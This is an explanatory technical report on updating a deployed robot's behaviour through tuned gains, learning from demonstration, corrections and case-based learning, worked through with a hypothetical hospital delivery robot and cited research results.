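# Updating a robot's behaviour after deployment by demonstration, by stored cases and by reinforcement learning

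## What a behavioural configuration is and what it means to update it

A robot's behavioural configuration is everything adjustable in its software that determines what it does in a given situation. This can include plain numbers, such as how much weight the robot gives to avoiding obstacles, as well as written rules, records of past situations and the parameters of a neural network. Engineers usually settle the configuration before the robot ships. Updating it means changing it afterwards, while the robot is in service. The main ways to do this are learning from people's demonstrations, learning from stored cases, and reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score.

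A robot's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. The configuration determines the policy. Changing the configuration usually changes the policy too, though often in ways that nobody could predict from the change itself.

### Weighted behaviours

Behaviour-based robotics, a school of design that took shape in the 1980s, offers the simplest case. Its robots run several simple behaviours at once instead of following a master plan for every movement. In *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (Arkin, 1989), each behaviour responds to the sensors with its own velocity vector (a direction and a speed), and the robot adds these vectors to get its motion command.

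Some behaviours should count for more than others, so each has a gain, a number that multiplies its vector before the addition. Balch and Arkin (1999), in *Behavior-based Formation Control for Multi-robot Teams*, simulated robots driving in formation with a gain of 1.5 on avoiding obstacles, 2.0 on avoiding other robots, 1.0 on holding formation and 0.8 on heading for the goal. When such a team meets a barrier wider than itself, a high formation gain keeps it together as it goes round, while a goal gain much higher than the formation gain splits it into groups. The ratio between these two gains determines whether the team splits, without an explicit rule for splitting.

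Now take a hospital delivery robot with only two behaviours, "go to goal" and "avoid obstacles":

v = g1·(goal vector) + g2·(avoidance vector)

The goal vector has length 1 and points at the destination. For avoidance, the robot can use Balch and Arkin's formula, in which an obstacle pushes the robot directly away with strength (S − d)/(S − R). Here d is the distance to the obstacle's centre, R is the obstacle's radius and S is the distance at which the push begins. In this example, S is 2.5 metres, a person counts as an obstacle of radius 0.5 metres, and v is in metres per second. The engineers tuned the robot in empty corridors and settled on g1 = 1 and g2 = 0.5.

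A nurse stands one metre away, 0.8 metres ahead of the robot and 0.6 metres to its left. The push away from her has strength 0.75, with components of 0.6 backwards and 0.45 to the right. Halving the push and adding the goal vector makes the robot move forward at 0.7 and to the right at about 0.23. It slows a little and veers away from her, which is reasonable in a quiet building where it meets people only occasionally.

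But the corridor is now crowded, and a second person stands at the same distance on the other side. The sideways pushes cancel, the backward ones add up to 1.2, and the command is 0.4 metres per second straight ahead, into a gap of 20 centimetres. Raising g2 to 1 works well for the lone nurse; the robot slows to 0.4 and moves right at 0.45. With two people, it gives a command of −0.2, so the robot backs away until the pushes balance the pull of the goal, then stays there without delivering the lunches. At the original spot, any g2 above about 0.83 makes the robot reverse.

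Arkin had already warned of such dead spots in 1989, and Balch and Arkin made their robots wander randomly, with a small gain of 0.1, partly to free them. The distance S also matters. In *Case-Based Reactive Navigation*, Ram, Arkin and colleagues (1997) showed that a simulated robot needed a large value of S to get out of a dead end, but took a worse path with the same value in a slightly different one. They concluded that the best settings for one environment will probably do less well in another, and that a single building may contain several environments.

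### Trees, case libraries and large networks

A robot can keep several sets of gains and switch between them. *Interactive Multi-Robot Flocking with Gesture Responsiveness and Musical Accompaniment*, a 2024 paper on robots that move with human performers, describes named "weight modes", each a set of values for seven gains. At first a choreographer watched the scene and picked the mode, but the team later decided to train a classifier to pick it. That system's configuration includes the classifier as well as the gains, because retraining the classifier would change what the robots do even if every mode stayed the same.

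Other robots choose between actions instead of blending them. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) describes a behaviour tree as a policy laid out as a branching diagram. The leaves are actions and yes-or-no conditions. A signal runs down from the root at a regular rate, and every node it reaches returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node goes on to its next branch only if the last one succeeded, and a fallback node only if the last one failed. A delivery robot might have a fallback node with three branches: take the main corridor, take the service lift, call a porter. The configuration of a behaviour tree is its shape, the order of its branches and the thresholds in its conditions.

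In a case library, the adjustable part is a collection of records. Ram and colleagues' system stores each set of behaviour settings with the kind of surroundings it suits, and retrieves the set when the robot's surroundings match. Adding a record for "crowded corridor at lunchtime" would change how the robot drives in those conditions without changing the program code.

In the newest robots, most of the configuration is in a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot motion. Its makers start with a network trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as π(A | I, ℓ, q). Given images I, an instruction ℓ and readings q of the robot's own joints, the network produces A, a short run of future actions. Most recent models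 in their survey have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The usual way to fit such a model to a particular robot or task is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. One fine-tuning recipe, which also changed how the network outputs actions, raised the average success rate of a model called OpenVLA on a standard set of simulated tasks from 76.5 to 97.1 per cent.

In a delivery robot built this way, the tendency to keep clear of people is spread over the network, so there is no g2 for an engineer to increase by hand. The instruction is an input, so asking for linen instead of lunch does not change the configuration. But an instruction that the software adds to every request is part of the configuration, because it shapes every run until somebody removes it.

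### A fast loop and a slow loop

These designs have little in common as software, so a single description that fits them all is useful. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) describe a deployed robot by a five-part state, s = (π, Φ, M, W, B). They wrote it for humanoids, but it fits a wheeled cart equally well.

| Part | What it holds | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
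| Policy (π) | Control and decisions | The two behaviours and their gains |
| Perception (Φ) | Software that turns sensor data into estimates | The person detector |
| Memory (M) | Skills, past experience, learned models of the world | Records of earlier corridors |
| Workflow (W) | How the robot divides up and plans a task | The order of stops, when to use the lift |
| Body (B) | The body as the software represents it | Wheel diameter, position of the laser scanner |

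In the last row, wheel wear changes the robot, but the update happens only when the software revises the stored diameter.

The parts also depend on one another. A better person detector finds people whom the old one missed. Each of them adds a push to the sum, so the robot may now get stuck in places it used to pass, even though neither gain has changed.

Nguyen and colleagues then separate two time scales. The fast loop runs over milliseconds to seconds. At each step t the robot takes in an observation x and acts, a(t) = π(x(t)), and throughout this loop all five parts stay fixed. The slow loop runs over hours to months, and each of its steps, numbered τ, may replace the state:

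s(τ+1) = E(s(τ), e(τ), θ(τ))

Here E is the updating procedure, θ holds its settings, and e is the experience gathered since deployment. The state now in use, s(τ), is the incumbent. The proposed state, s(τ+1), is a candidate until it passes a check that the change is admissible and the system commits it.

The slow loop's objective adds up the robot's usefulness over its whole deployment, not just at the next task. At every update, it subtracts a penalty for changing the robot faster than anyone can verify the changes and another for losing abilities the robot already had. For the delivery robot, a g2 that handles the lunchtime crowd but strands the robot at a narrow doorway every night could score worse than leaving the gains unchanged.

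### What counts as an update

When the delivery robot swerves around the nurse, its command changes from moment to moment, but g1 and g2 stay the same. The robot is reacting to a sensor, which happens entirely in the fast loop. In behaviour trees, reacting can be hard to tell apart from updating the configuration. Iovino and colleagues describe one kind of fallback node that sorts its branches by a score computed from the present state of the world, and another that reorders its branches using a record of which actions have succeeded. From outside, both look like a robot changing its preferences. But the scoring node would give the same order tomorrow in the same situation, while the record-keeping node might not, because its history has changed the policy.

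A robot that changes its settings during a run is adapting, but this counts as updating only if something carries over to later runs. Ram and colleagues' system switches between sets of behaviour settings and fine-tunes them step by step as it drives. It never modifies the cases in its library, so the next run begins from the same library, and they say that the system is not learning settings for future use. Su (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects*, describes a household robot that does update its behaviour. The robot finds the quick-wash setting on a washing machine by pressing buttons and watching, and the update occurs when, after several successes, it keeps a short fixed sequence that does the job directly. In Su's experiments on rebuilding such routines, their average length fell from 13 actions to 4.

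A manufacturer's ordinary software release, such as one that fixes a bug or adds a feature, makes a lasting change and may replace every part of the state. It is not an update in the sense used here, because the change does not come from the robot's experience in service. If the manufacturer fine-tunes a network on recordings from a thousand delivery robots and sends the result back to them, the change does come from experience and counts as an update, even though the training happened in a data centre.

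Nguyen and colleagues require a change to be driven by experience, to persist and to be autonomous, meaning that the robot has some means of starting its own exploration or revision. The first two conditions suit this report, but the third is too strict because it would exclude a porter who takes the robot by the handle and shows it how to pass a crowd. The third is also hard to reconcile with their own category of "passive" self-evolution, in which only outside data and control trigger the change. In this report, an update is therefore a lasting change to the configuration that comes from experience, whether or not the robot initiates it.

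### A robot that changes only its notes

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a large network whose parameters never change. After each trip, the robot writes a line in a file, such as "Ward 4 corridor full at noon, use the east lift", and the software feeds the file into the network at the start of the next trip. Does adding a line to the file count as updating the robot?

Mathematically, changing the notes can be treated either as giving the same policy a different input or as changing the policy. On the first reading, the network is a fixed function of the camera images and the notes. The second reading can be illustrated with a system of this general kind that Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) built in *VLRLA*, in which a memory of earlier attempts and their rewards steers a robot while the parameters stay fixed. They write the policy as π(a | o, ℓ, C), where o is the current observation,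 ℓ the instruction and C the history so far. For a fixed C, this is an ordinary mapping from observation and instruction to action. A different C gives a different mapping and so, by the definition above, a different policy.

A robot's behaviour can change while its network's parameters stay fixed, and the effect need not be small. On six simulated tasks it had not seen before, Shi and colleagues' system averaged 60.6 per cent success, against 53.3 per cent for the model it was built on. A reinforcement-learning method that does change the network's parameters reached 60.8 per cent. Part of the system's gain may come from the extra module trained before deployment rather than from the memory it fills afterwards, so the figures do not isolate the memory's contribution.

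The notes are therefore part of the configuration, and a robot that writes them is making an update to itself that lasts as long as the notes do. Nguyen and colleagues agree at least that changes outside the network count as updates, including changes to skill libraries and workflows. The memory that Shi and colleagues describe is a borderline case, because it persists between attempts but starts each new series of attempts empty.

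On this view, a robot that writes the note "lift out of order" has updated itself, though "updated" seems too strong a word for such a small change. It is probably sensible to accept that the boundary is blurred and to ask how long a note lasts and how widely it applies. "Lift out of order today" describes the world and soon expires, whereas "Never use the lift" is a rule. Timing matters more in practice. If a note takes effect as soon as the robot writes it, each note creates a new incumbent immediately, and nobody can examine it first as a candidate. An engineer who compares the network's parameters before and after will find no difference.

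### Why anyone changes a working robot

Robots need updating because they stay in service for years while the conditions they were tuned for change. In a hospital, for example, a new clinic may crowd the corridors, staff may want the robot to carry blood samples as well as meals, or patients on a new ward may walk more slowly than the visitors the robot encountered before. The robot's sensors also drift and its motors wear. Nguyen and colleagues group such causes under a changing world and a changing robot. They add changing knowledge and changing intelligence, though these seem more like things one would want from a robot than events that happen to it.

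Engineers can retune by hand, and that may be the best option when there are only two gains, but it scales badly. Ram and colleagues describe the usual procedure as trying settings and measuring the results until further changes bring no visible improvement, and all of that work tunes the robot for only one environment.

Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, wants to automate much of this labour. In October 2026 its founder, Wang Xingxing, presented a "self-evolving" development system called Unitree Rehearsal, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026), which drew on reporting by the South China Morning Post. Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides entra en otra* describes the development loop. AI agents search for research papers and write control code, then test the code and train with it in simulation.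 The best results are verified for use on real robots, and a separate evaluation system, with human help where necessary, scores them for the next round. Wang complains that, with the present method, a skill that works in the laboratory may need reworking in a new place.

Much of that loop, as described, is a faster way for a manufacturer to develop software. It becomes updating in the sense used here to the extent that it uses data from robots in the field. Wang hopes that more robots at work will supply more data and so lead to better models. For now the loop is closer to a proof of concept, and Xataka notes that its efficiency and real-world success remain unproven. Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026) reports that Wang also said in November that automated self-improvement has moved more slowly in robotics than in large AI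 models. In the same speech he called deploying 10,000 robots for testing and evaluation "entirely manageable" in cost and technology.

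## Learning from demonstration

Learning from demonstration updates a robot's behaviour using recorded examples of a person doing the task. The teacher does not have to write code or know which numbers in the software to change. A porter who thinks the delivery robot passes people too closely can show it how to leave more room.

A teacher can take hold of a robot's arm and move it through the task, or drive the robot remotely with a joystick. Either way, the robot's own sensors record the situation and its body makes the motion. Sometimes the teacher does the task while the robot's cameras record it. This is the least work for the teacher, but the software then has to adapt the person's movements to the robot's different body. The teacher can also let the robot work by itself and take over when it makes a mistake.

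*A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration* (Billing and Hellström, 2010) divides learning for robots built from simple behaviours into three stages: cutting the recording into segments, recognising which behaviours each segment contains, and coordinating those behaviours. On a delivery trip, the cuts might fall where the robot enters and leaves the lift. In a corridor, both of the delivery robot's behaviours are always running, so it only has to learn how to coordinate them, which means finding g1 and g2.

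### Copying the teacher's actions

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, treats each moment of a recording as a pair: an observation x and the action a that the teacher took. Training searches for the policy π that minimises

L(π) = average of ℓ(π(x), a) over the recorded pairs

Here the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the policy's action departs from the teacher's. For a velocity command, it could be the squared difference between the two. The average covers only situations the teacher encountered, and it does not measure whether the lunches arrive. Fine-tuning a vision-language-action model on demonstrations usually means adjusting billions of parameters to minimise a loss of this kind.

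The delivery robot has two numbers to fit. Suppose the porter takes the joystick when the nurse is standing 0.8 metres ahead and 0.6 metres to the left. Writing the forward part of each vector first and the rightward part second, the goal vector is (1, 0) and the avoidance vector is (−0.6, 0.45). The porter slows the robot to 0.4 metres per second forward and steers it right at 0.45, so

g1 − 0.6·g2 = 0.4
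0.45·g2 = 0.45

The second equation gives g2 = 1, and the first then gives g1 = 1. One moment of driving has doubled the weight on avoiding people and left the weight on the goal unchanged.

In the crowded corridor, with one person on each side, the avoidance vector is (−1.2, 0), which lies along the same line as the goal vector. The porter creeps forward at 0.2 metres per second until the people step aside. Because the two vectors lie along the same line, this gives only one equation, g1 − 1.2·g2 = 0.2. Gains of 0.8 and 0.5 satisfy it, as do gains of 1.4 and 1. In an empty corridor, the first pair would drive the robot at 0.8 metres per second and the second at 1.4, but this difference can't be detected from the porter's behaviour in the crowded corridor.

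No pair of gains fits both demonstrations, because the gains that fit the nurse demonstration give a speed of −0.2 in the crowd, where the porter drove at 0.2. The porter drove consistently, but two fixed gains cannot reproduce that driving. The least-squares compromise is g1 = 0.92 and g2 = 0.69. With those gains the robot passes the nurse faster than the porter did and gives her less room, and it moves through the crowd at less than half the porter's speed.

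### Weights learned from a joystick

Olenderski, Nicolescu and Louis (2005), in *Robot Learning by Demonstration Using Forward Models of Schema-Based Behaviors*, learned gains in much this way on a simulated Pioneer, a small wheeled robot. A person drove it with a joystick while two behaviours each computed a vector without acting on it. They used only the demonstrated heading, not the speed, so they could recover only the ratio of the two weights. At each time step the software calculated the ratio that would produce that heading, and afterwards it averaged the ratios over the whole run.

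When the demonstrated heading almost coincided with one of the two vectors, the calculation gave ratios in the thousands or hundreds of thousands, which the researchers discarded before averaging. The delivery robot would have the same problem with a person one metre away but only four centimetres off its line. The sideways push would be 0.03, so a wobble of 0.03 metres per second in the porter's hand would change g2 by 1.

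In the first experiment the two behaviours were "avoid" and "wander", which pulls the robot towards open space. Three demonstrations through a narrow corridor gave "wander" between 7.8 and 14.4 times the weight of "avoid". A medium corridor gave it 3.2 to 3.8 times the weight, and a wide one 0.4 to 0.6 times. The robot trained in the medium corridor then drove through medium and wide corridors but backed out of the narrow one, though its software stored no corridor widths. The wide range for the narrow corridor suggests that quite different weights can produce the same behaviour.

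A second experiment replaced "wander" with attraction to a goal. The person reached the goal by taking a route around a tight corridor. The robot trained on that run stopped at the corridor's entrance, where the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the walls were equal. Olenderski and colleagues had expected this. The learned weights kept the robot from entering the corridor but did not reproduce the person's detour.

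In *Learning Behavior Fusion from Demonstration*, Nicolescu, Jenkins and colleagues later moved the method to a physical robot with ten behaviours. Because one motion can fit many combinations of weights, their software kept many candidates and rated each one against the demonstration as it went along. In five of six runs, the robot reached all three goals, keeping left, centre and right on successive legs as its teacher had done. In the other run, a change in the lighting hid the last goal from its camera.

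Their simulations also showed a limit on what a demonstration can teach. They drove the robot around a building in four different styles (keeping right, keeping to the centre, keeping left and weaving) and got the same wall-hugging behaviour each time. The demonstrations set weights on the robot's existing behaviours, and none of these could represent the difference, because the robot had a single attraction to walls that did not distinguish left from right. After they split this attraction into left and right versions, the robot learned which side to prefer.

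### Small errors on a long trip

A cloned policy can match the teacher closely on the recordings and still do badly when it controls the robot. Let ε be the probability that it picks the wrong action at a given step, measured in situations from the recordings. If the robot stayed in such situations, it would make about εT errors in T steps. But one error can take it somewhere the teacher never went, and because the policy has no training data there, it may then go wrong at every remaining step. The first error can come at any of the T steps and lead to as many as T errors in total, so the expected number of errors can reach the order of εT².

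Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state this as a bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

J is the total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and π* is the teacher's policy. The worst-case bound is tight, because in some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses a command five times a second on a 100-second trip, so T is 500, and ε is 0.001. Then εT is 0.5, or one error every two trips, while εT² is 250, or half the steps in the trip. If the trip takes twice as long, εT rises to 1 and εT² to 1,000, so every step could go wrong.

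Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The teacher drives first, and the software trains a policy on the recording. Then the learner drives while the teacher labels each situation it gets into with the right action. The software adds these labels to all the earlier data and retrains, and the cycle repeats. Now ε measures errors in situations the learner visits, and the extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. For example, u is small beside a nurse in a wide corridor, because a good driver recovers in a few steps. At the top of a staircase, u could be as large as the number of steps left in the trip, which would remove the advantage over plain cloning.

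Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track floating in space. Extra laps by the human expert did not make the cloned driver fall off less often, because the laps were all alike and included no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with one lap of learner driving, the driver never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting free.

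### Corrections while the robot works

DAgger is hard for a human teacher, because a porter cannot name the correct velocity five times a second while the robot is driving. In human-gated correction, the porter watches and takes the controls when things go wrong. *DeMaVLA* (2026), on a robot that folds clothes, describes this with a switch h. The robot carries out the person's action when h = 1 and its own when h = 0. The software records corrective data only while h = 1, then trains on the data from every round. This is practical but loses some of DAgger's coverage, because the software gets no label for a near miss that the porter lets pass.

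The robot company AgiBot applied the method to ten two-armed robots at once in *SOP* (2026). Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, and all ten ran the same vision-language-action model. The robots sent their recordings to a central computer, which trained the model on a mix of these and older demonstrations and sent new parameters back, typically within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot installed the parameters between attempts. After three hours the shared model succeeded in 94 per cent of grocery trials, 96 per cent of laundry trials and 98 per cent of box trials. It outperformed a version trained with RECAP, a reinforcement-learning method that also uses corrections.

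The same experiments give good evidence that corrections contain something ordinary demonstrations lack, and they extend the kart result to real robots. With a weaker starting model, 80 additional hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 per cent, while three hours of running the robots and correcting them raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 per cent. The three hours are clock time, and several robots may have been collecting data at once, but even four robots would total only 12 robot-hours.

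AgiBot ran an experimental fleet, and a typical training session included about 70 per cent of the grocery items in the test, so performance on unfamiliar items could be lower. The published algorithm also has no check between training and release, so each new version replaces the current one on every robot as soon as it arrives.

Supervising a robot takes people's time, though less as the robot improves. In *Recova* (2026), a person took over in seven of eight attempts at drawing a mahjong tile in the first round of DAgger, and in none of seven in the fourth. Fine-tuning on the corrections raised mean success across the paper's tasks from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent. Robots can also keep working during training. In *Mulligan* (2026), robots and their operators together completed 98 per cent of 1,009 attempts while the policy was still learning.

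Some companies now sell this way of working. Reimagine Robotics (2026), founded by former leaders of an applied robotics team at Google DeepMind, announced in August that factory workers can show its robots a task, watch them try it and correct them on the spot. Its robots tend 3D printers overnight at a plastics business, and three of them help to take apart used hard drives. The company says that the time needed to prototype and test a new behaviour on the hard-drive project fell from about a day to about ten minutes. It gave no success rates, so this figure doesn't show how well the new behaviours work.

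### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to estimate what the teacher was trying to achieve. It represents the goal as a reward, a number that scores a whole run, and usually builds the reward from features:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + …

Each feature f measures a property of the run, such as its length, and each weight w sets how much that property matters. The software estimates weights under which the demonstrated run has a high reward. A planner then searches for the behaviour with the highest reward.

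Suppose the porter can lead the delivery robot down a 60-metre corridor with five people in it or a 90-metre corridor with one, and chooses the longer. If each metre adds a penalty of 1 and each person adds a penalty of w, the longer corridor has the lower total when 90 + w is less than 60 + 5w, so w must be above 7.5. The next day, only two people are standing in the short corridor. A robot that copied the porter's turns would still go the long way, while one that had estimated w as 10 would take the short corridor, where the total penalty is 80 rather than 100.

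But any w above 7.5 is consistent with the porter's choice, and a robot with w = 40 would still take the long way the next day. A common version of the method allows for a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes by making the probability of a run proportional to exp(R), so one odd detour shifts the estimate without ruling out any value of w.

Within the configuration, cloning changes the policy's parameters, such as g1 and g2 or the numbers inside a network, while inverse reinforcement learning changes the weights in the reward. The planner then works out new behaviour from those weights. Estimating them well is therefore more useful, but errors are also more dangerous, because the weight on passing people, for example, affects every route in the hospital.

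A robot can also learn from a single correction by inferring the reason for it, without changing the rest of its behaviour. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), when a person takes over, a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text) proposes explanations, and the software tests them against the recording. It stores the explanation it selects as a penalty that applies only in certain situations and steers the robot while the network's parameters stay fixed. Other systems, such as the robot in Fox News' *Robots learn 1,000 tasks in one day from a single demo*, are closer to case-based learning because they retrieve and reuse earlier demonstrations.

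### Right behaviour, wrong features

The porter may have taken the detour for a reason unrelated to people, such as a wet floor in the short corridor. If the reward has no feature for wet floors, the software will attribute the detour to the features it does have. The robot will then seem to have learned correctly until the floor dries and the detour is no longer needed.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, studies this kind of error. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the user tells it not to spill coffee on the laptop. A system that can only add features adds "distance to laptop". The arm now keeps clear of the laptop, so the problem appears solved, but the arm may still carry coffee over a phone on the next table.

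FLEX uses a language model to edit its set of features after each spoken or typed correction. The model can add a missing feature, widen a narrow one (from laptops to electronics, for example) or remove an irrelevant one, such as the distance to a wooden bowl. FLEX then uses demonstrations to set the weights on the resulting features.

In simulated navigation, the researchers scored each method from 0, the worst possible behaviour, to 1, the best. When a correction required only adding a feature, FLEX and the method that could only add features both scored 1.00. When a correction required widening an existing feature, FLEX scored 0.91 and the add-only method scored 0.59. In longer sequences, the researchers changed the objects on the table after each correction. FLEX needed one or two corrections to learn what the user wanted and kept performing well. The other methods got worse as corrections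 accumulated, because they picked up irrelevant features and kept the narrow ones.

In a study, 12 participants rated FLEX significantly higher than either alternative on understanding their intent. They were correcting a simulated arm to match preferences that the researchers had assigned, which is easier than finding out what someone wants in their own kitchen. FLEX also does badly with unusual personal preferences, because it relies on the language model's common sense. It uses a correction only to decide which features matter. The most likely complaint about a hospital robot, "Stay even further away from people", is mostly about how much weight to give distance from people, and FLEX would not use that part of the correction.

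### Teachers who get it wrong

Some demonstrations are careless or malicious, but honest teachers also make mistakes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote operation supervised simulated robots on three tasks and tended to step in when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, according to a reference estimate of how well each action would turn out.

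This is hard to reconcile with AgiBot's results if each correction is seen as the right answer. Probably the individual actions are noisy, but the corrections as a whole still take the robot through recoveries that its earlier data lacked. However, *ROVE* (2026) warns that a humanoid trained to treat every intervention as expert work can learn its operator's hesitations and errors, and instead uses reinforcement learning to estimate which parts are worth keeping.

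Teachers can also disagree. If one porter passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a policy trained to output a single velocity with the smallest squared error will average the two and steer the robot straight at the obstacle. A network that outputs a range of possible actions can keep both options, but the robot still has to take one. Nicolescu and colleagues note that a single teacher who acts differently in similar situations also makes the weights harder to infer.

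Software can address both ambiguity and error through active queries, which request help where a demonstration would be most informative. After the crowd demonstration, the delivery robot cannot distinguish gains of 0.8 and 0.5 from gains of 1.4 and 1. One second of driving in an empty corridor would give g1 directly, and the crowd demonstration would then give g2. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), software determines when to switch control between robot and operator, and returns it to the robot once the situation again resembles the demonstrations. Over seven tasks, two rounds of this raised mean success by 49.1 percentage points, more than manual switching did, and took about 74 per cent less extra recording time than collecting more full demonstrations.

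More varied demonstrations also help. The handbook chapter *Robot Programming by Demonstration* describes a robot that learns a chess move from several examples, each starting with the hand in a different place. Whatever stays the same across the examples is more likely to be the point of the task. Corrections can also vary in timing. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compared takeovers before and after an error. On putting a lemon in a drawer, human-gated training succeeded 20 per cent of the time with late corrections, 36 per cent with early ones and 60 per cent with a mixture. The mixture was also best on the other three tasks. However, a preference-based training method given the mixture did worse than the original policy on three of the four tasks, so the benefit of varied data depends on the training method.

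A list of named, weighted features also lets engineers inspect what the robot has learned before it meets the next situation. Someone who reads "distance to laptop" can ask about phones before the robot spills something on one. In FLEX, however, a language model also writes the code that computes each feature, and a feature named "distance to electronics" may not measure that distance. To check, engineers have to run the code on a scene with a phone on the table.

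## Case-based learning

In case-based learning, a robot updates its behaviour by changing a library of cases. Each case records a situation, what the robot did and what happened as a result. A library can hold a separate pair of gains for each of the porter's two demonstrations, which is useful because no single pair could fit both.

Case-based reasoning uses the library of stored cases to handle the current situation. It becomes learning only when someone or something adds, edits or deletes a case.

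### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) summarises the traditional method in four steps: the system retrieves similar past cases, reuses their solutions, revises them to fit, and retains the new experience.

Retrieval needs a measure of similarity. A common choice is a weighted distance between the current situation x and a stored case c:

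d = √(w1·(x1 − c1)² + w2·(x2 − c2)² + …)

Each x is a feature of the situation, such as the width of the corridor or the number of people in it, and each weight w sets how much a difference in that feature counts. A smaller d means a more similar case.

Suppose the delivery robot uses one feature, the number of people per ten metres of corridor, with a weight of 1. Its library holds two cases taken from the porter's driving:

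| Case | People per 10 metres | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Busy corridor | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The first pair of gains reproduces the porter's path around the nurse. The second reproduces the porter's speed of 0.2 metres per second between two people standing side by side.

Now the robot enters a corridor with two people per ten metres. This is at distance 1 from the quiet case and distance 3 from the busy one. Weighting each case by 1/d, and scaling the weights to add up to 1, gives the quiet case 75 per cent and the busy case 25 per cent:

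g2 = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.92

With this gain, the robot passes a lone nurse at 0.45 metres per second forward and 0.41 to the right, close to what the porter did. But when it meets two people side by side, the command is 1 − 1.2 × 0.92, or about −0.1, and the robot backs away. The blend is sensible on average but fails here because 0.92 is above the limit of about 0.83 for that spot.

So the software has to revise its solution. It detects that the robot has stopped making progress and lowers g2 until it moves again; at 0.75 the robot edges forward at 0.1 metres per second. The software then retains the result as a third case, with two people per ten metres and gains of 1 and 0.75. Only this last step updates the robot. The next corridor like this one will match the new case exactly, and the software will use that case alone.

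### Ten hand-written cases

Ram and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a navigation system that stores no new cases, so it shows what its case library can do without learning. They wrote the library's ten cases by hand after several hundred trial runs. The "squeezing" case, for example, lowers the obstacle gain and raises the goal gain. The "repulsion" case makes the goal gain negative so that the robot backs away before trying again.

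Each case in this system gives a range for each setting and how much the setting may change at each step. When the software retrieves a case, it picks a random value within each range and then adjusts it as the robot drives. On open ground, for instance, it gradually removes the random wandering that helps the robot get out of dead ends.

The index describes the robot's surroundings and recent progress. One feature is clutter, the number of obstacles in range divided by five. Others record whether the way to the goal is clear, whether the robot has been circling, and how long its path is compared with the straight line. A case scores one point for each matching feature and half a point for a near match, but three points if the way to the goal is clear in both the case and the current scene. The robot selects the case with the highest score.

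Ram and colleagues tried two rules for when to switch cases. The robot can look for a better case at every step, or it can wait until the current one is failing, meaning the robot is wandering too far or going in circles. Under the second rule, the software is not allowed to choose the failing case again.

They tested both in 300 random simulated worlds. Where obstacles covered half the ground, fixed settings tuned for sparse worlds needed more than 1,125 steps on average, while the case-based versions needed roughly 40 to 95. Fixed settings tuned for crowded worlds are a fairer comparison, and they still took 2.15 times as many steps as the version that reconsidered at every step. The fixed settings needed less computing time, but on a real robot sensing and moving would probably take far longer than the computing.

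The hand-written library began with squeezing and "ballooning" (swinging wide around obstacles) because these were expected to be good general strategies. Neither was among the most used cases, and in one large set of simulations the robot used only five of the ten cases.

### Learning the cases

Likhachev and Arkin (2001), in *Spatio-Temporal Case-Based Reasoning for Behavioral Selection*, indexed the system's cases by space and time and tested it in simulation and on real robots. According to Kira and Arkin's *Forgetting Bad Behavior*, the software divides the space around the robot into four sectors and rates how passable each one is by the size and distance of its largest cluster of obstacles. The index also stores the robot's average speed over a short and a long period. These averages help distinguish a robot that has just stopped from one that has been stuck for a minute, since the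 two may have the same surroundings but need different cases.

The software first finds the cases whose surroundings are most similar to the robot's current ones, then narrows these down by recent speed and picks one of those left at random. A short decision tree then determines whether to switch to it, based on how long the current case has been active and how the robot is progressing. Without this check, a robot on the border between two cases could switch back and forth between them.

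People still had to write this library until 2002, when the laboratory enabled the robot to start with no cases. When no stored case is similar enough, the software creates one by copying the settings of the nearest case and using the current surroundings as the new index. If the match is close enough, it adapts the nearest case instead. The more successful that case has been, the closer the match must be, so that a good case isn't spoilt by adapting it to a situation it was not meant for.

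Each case improves by a kind of hill-climbing. It stores its settings O and a direction of change A, and whenever the software applies the case it sets

O ← O + A

A stays the same while the robot approaches its goal at a good speed, meaning above 90 per cent of roughly the best speed this case has achieved. Otherwise, the software first sets A ← −λA + νR, which reverses A, shortens it and adds a random change R. By this measure, a case that backs the robot out of a dead end would count as a failure, so when the robot has made no progress, the software waits until another case has been used before evaluating the earlier one.

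The gain on avoiding obstacles may never fall below the sum of the other gains. In the delivery robot, this limit would keep g2 from being smaller than g1, which rules out the busy-corridor case. The limit is still reasonable, because with g2 at 0.67 the robot would keep moving forward at 0.33 metres per second even under the full push from one person standing directly in its path.

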